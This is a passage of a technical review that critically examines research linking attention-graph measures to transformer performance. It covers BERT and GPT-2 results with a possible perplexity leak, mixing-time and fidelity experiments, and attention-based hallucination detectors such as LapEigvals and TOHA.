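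BP-High improves on the original BERT-Mini by 1.05 points, or 15 questions. If the two models had answered separate sets of questions, the standard error of the difference would be 1.7 points. The improvement of 2.43 points in BERT-Medium is also less than two standard errors. Because the models answered the same questions, the true standard error could be smaller, but calculating it would require their individual answers.

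The evidence against GTD is statistically stronger than the evidence for these improvements. BP-High and BP-Low differ by 3.8 standard errors in BERT-Mini, and BP-Low and the original differ by 3.6 in BERT-Medium. Neither BP-Low model can be distinguished from guessing.

These errors reflect only the choice of questions. Each version of these very small models was trained only once, so the results don't show how much accuracy varies between training runs.

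The averages for BERT-Small on GLUE, a collection of nine language tasks, differ between two tables in the paper.

| BERT-Small version | Average in the main results | Average in the detailed results |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 54.03 | 56.63 |
| BP-High | 57.61 | 57.99 |
| BP-Low | 51.89 | 57.52 |
| BP-ElemMul | 54.83 | 56.89 |

The scores for the nine tasks match the detailed averages except for BP-Low's, which should be 57.40. The main table gives BP-Low the same figure as BERT-Mini, which suggests a copying error. In the detailed results, BP-High's advantage over the original shrinks from 3.6 points to 1.4, and BP-Low moves from last place to second.

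In another comparison, BERT-Small with BP-High scored 71.63% on QNLI, which asks whether a sentence answers a question, and 29.65% on SQuAD. BP-High beat two other methods for preventing attention collapse on both tasks, but the comparison leaves out the unmodified model. Elsewhere the paper reports 71.68% and 30.08% for the original BERT-Small, so none of the three methods improved on it.

The results for decoders are harder to explain. BP-High lowered WikiText perplexity from 297.1 to 68.4 in the smallest GPT-2 model, from 321.4 to 75.0 in the next and from 67.5 to 6.8 in the largest. The last figure is lower than the 7.71 that Sok and colleagues reported for Llama-3.1-8B, although the two tests may have used different texts and tokenisers. The largest model's accuracy barely changed on two other tasks, though such a large improvement in prediction should help there too. It rose from 20.04%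 to 21.10% on RACE-Middle and fell from 39.60% to 39.57% on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, and was worse than guessing on both.

The paper doesn't explain the figure. One possible cause is that information about later words leaked into the predictions. BP-High adjusts each row of attention using other rows, and the rows for later tokens depend on words the model is supposed to predict. If those rows affect earlier positions, perplexity can fall without the model improving. Lee and colleagues say they blocked messages from future tokens, so a leak would have to come from a coding error. One could test for a leak by changing the last word of a text and checking that all earlier predictions stay the same. Perplexity may also have been miscalculated.

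The published version of Lee and colleagues' paper appeared in Findings of EMNLP in November 2025. Its record listed no correction or revision as of January 2026.

### Mixing time and fidelity on synthetic tasks

Vitvitskyi, Araújo and colleagues came closer to a controlled experiment in *What makes a good feedforward computational graph?* (2025) by fixing the graph before training. They use two measures of how well a graph carries information to the last token. Mixing time is the number of steps a random walk needs to reach that token (lower is better), and minimax fidelity is the peak strength the weakest token's signal reaches there (higher is better).

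Mixing time and fidelity can conflict. If n = 256 tokens form a line, with each connected only to itself and the next token, the average mixing time is about 3n/2, or 384 steps. If every token instead connects to all later ones, the average is at most 2 + 2log₂n, or 18 steps. But the line's fidelity is about √(n/π) times, or nine times, that of the fully connected graph, which immediately averages all the tokens together.

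Vitvitskyi and colleagues used FunSearch, an automated search that evolves programs, to find a graph with high fidelity and a short mixing time. They then adapted the result so that each token had few incoming edges and any token could serve as the last one. On this graph and several others, they trained attention-based models to do three tasks:

- find the category of the largest number in a sequence;
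- find the category of the second-largest number;
- decide whether a string of bits contains an odd or even number of ones.

Training used sequences of up to 256 items, and the tests used 16 to 1,024. The graph from FunSearch generally did best among the sparse graphs. It clearly led on finding the second-largest number and on parity, and it did about as well as another sparse graph on finding the largest number. On parity, it matched the fully connected graph with far fewer edges.

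This is evidence that the choice of graph affects performance, and that the two measures can help choose one. It doesn't show how much either measure contributes, because the graphs also differ in their number and arrangement of edges. Vitvitskyi and colleagues give accuracy curves but no correlation between accuracy and the measures. On the parity task, the FunSearch graph had higher fidelity than the fully connected graph but was not more accurate. Both measures are also calculated as if a token weights all its edges equally, whereas the trained models learned their own attention weights.

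Sáez de Ocáriz Borde applied similar measures to learned attention in the small decoders that copied or shifted a sequence. The decoders had different numbers of heads but the same number of parameters. The table gives the average number of steps a walk needed to reach the last token, with a cut-off of 100 steps.

| Heads | Copying, layer 2 | Copying, layer 4 | Shifting, layer 2 | Shifting, layer 4 |
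|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 77.9 | 73.5 | 47.8 | 43.1 |
| 4 | 3.7 | 7.8 | 3.9 | 31.3 |
| 8 | 3.7 | 3.7 | 3.8 | 47.5 |
| 16 | 3.7 | 3.7 | 3.8 | 41.9 |

Mixing was usually faster with more heads. The exception was layer 4 on the shifting task, where mixing stayed slow and fidelity was 0.00% for every number of heads. The introduction claims that models with several heads performed better, but the paper reports neither accuracy nor loss. Its results therefore can't show whether mixing time is related to performance.

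The tasks are also poorly suited to answering that question. Copying a sequence requires no attention, because each position only has to output its own token. When shifting a sequence, nearly every position needs only the token before it. The first position would need the last token, which the causal mask hides. Neither task requires information from the whole sequence to reach the final token, as deciding parity does.

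### Predicting hallucinations from attention graphs

A measure might also predict which of a model's answers are wrong. Researchers have tested this for hallucinations, answers that are false or unsupported by the supplied text. They usually report AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen hallucination gets a higher score than a randomly chosen good answer. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect separation.

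Binkowski, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination Detection in LLMs Using Spectral Features of Attention Maps*, suspected that hallucinations result from bottlenecks in the flow of information. Their method, LapEigvals, uses the eigenvalues of the graph Laplacian, a common tool for finding bottlenecks in networks. For each head, the Laplacian is a diagonal matrix D minus the attention matrix, where entry d_ii is the average attention that token i receives from itself and later tokens.

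Under a causal mask the Laplacian is triangular, so its eigenvalues are its diagonal entries, d_ii − a_ii. If a token attends to itself with weight 0.5 and the only later token attends to it with weight 0.2, then d_ii is the average of the two weights, 0.35, and the eigenvalue is −0.15. These entries depend only on direct attention, so two heads with the same diagonals and column sums have the same eigenvalues, whatever indirect paths they contain. LapEigvals is therefore not a multi-hop measure, and its success would not be evidence that longer paths matter.

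Binkowski and colleagues trained a logistic regression on the largest eigenvalues from every head and layer to predict whether an answer was correct or hallucinated, using labels from GPT-4o-mini. They tested three models on six question sets. The table shows AUROC for Llama-3.1-8B on three of those sets.

| Method | Attention used | CoQA | TriviaQA | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttentionScore, no training | Each token's weight on itself, combined over heads | 0.493 | 0.532 | 0.541 |
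| AttnLogDet | The same, but separate for each head | 0.769 | 0.842 | 0.814 |
| AttnEigvals | The largest weights of tokens on themselves | 0.782 | 0.843 | 0.833 |
| LapEigvals | Attention received minus attention to itself | 0.830 | 0.889 | 0.829 |

Most of the improvement came from training a classifier, not from the graph. On TriviaQA, AUROC rose by 0.31 when a classifier learned to weight the heads, and by another 0.05 with the Laplacian. This comparison doesn't show whether LapEigvals is better than the model's own confidence or a classifier trained on hidden states, because all the methods in it use attention. The classifier also can't be transferred to a model with a different number of layers or heads.

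*Hallucination Detection in LLMs with Topological Divergence on Attention Graphs* (Bazarova, Volodichev and colleagues, 2025) proposes TOHA, a method that does allow indirect connections. TOHA is for models that answer from a supplied text. It gives the edge between two tokens a length of 1 minus the attention weight, then finds the set of edges with the smallest total length that connects every answer token to the prompt. A large total suggests that the answer has little basis in the prompt.

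Suppose an answer has two tokens. The first attends to a prompt token with a weight of 0.3. The second attends to the same prompt token with a weight of 0.5 and to the first answer token with a weight of 0.45. The length of each connection is one minus its attention weight. Connecting both answer tokens directly to the prompt gives a total length of 0.7 + 0.5 = 1.2. Connecting the first through the second gives 0.55 + 0.5 = 1.05, so TOHA uses the indirect connection. Information couldn't take this route in a decoder, because the first token can't read from the second. The total therefore measures how closely the tokens are connected, but doesn't show how information moved between them.

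TOHA averages the score over at most ten heads, which it selects using a small set of labelled answers. For each dataset, the table compares TOHA with the best of eight other methods, some of which use the model's confidence or repeated answers.

| Dataset | Mistral-7B: TOHA | Best other method | Llama-2-7B: TOHA | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MS MARCO | 0.76 | 0.68 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
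| CNN/DM and recent news | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| CoQA | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.90 | 0.76 |
| SQuAD | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| XSum | 0.66 | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.64 |

TOHA did well on questions about a passage but had no consistent advantage on the two summary datasets. For Mistral-7B, a simple measure of the model's uncertainty tied with TOHA on one summary dataset and beat it on the other. In this comparison, the methods that need repeated answers were limited to one to five extra answers to keep their running time close to TOHA's.

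The same few heads separated good answers from hallucinations on several datasets, and some of these heads copy text from the prompt. TOHA may therefore work mainly by detecting whether those heads attend to the prompt. Comparing TOHA with the total attention that the same heads give to the prompt would show whether the indirect connections improve its predictions.

The survey *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025) describes another method, HalluZig, which follows how the shape of the attention graph changes from layer to layer. Like LapEigvals, HalluZig trains a classifier on labelled answers. These detectors separate good answers from bad ones within one model, which is a different task from judging which of two models is better.

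### What would show a causal link

To show that GTD affects performance, an experiment would have to change GTD while keeping the training and the other properties of attention the same. This is possible in principle. A head that attends evenly to the two previous tokens has a much higher GTD than one that attends evenly to two scattered tokens, but both have the same attention entropy and can give each token the same total attention.

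Researchers could add a training penalty that pushes GTD towards one of several target values, and further penalties that hold entropy, attention to the first token and the size of each head's output constant. Every model would need the same data and number of training steps, with several random seeds for each target. A control group should have an equally strong penalty unrelated to GTD, because any added penalty can make a model worse.

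If accuracy then changed consistently with the target, GTD or something closely tied to it would be the likely cause. The two example heads also differ in how far away they read, which alone could affect accuracy, so researchers would need to change GTD in at least two unrelated ways and check that accuracy changed similarly in both cases.
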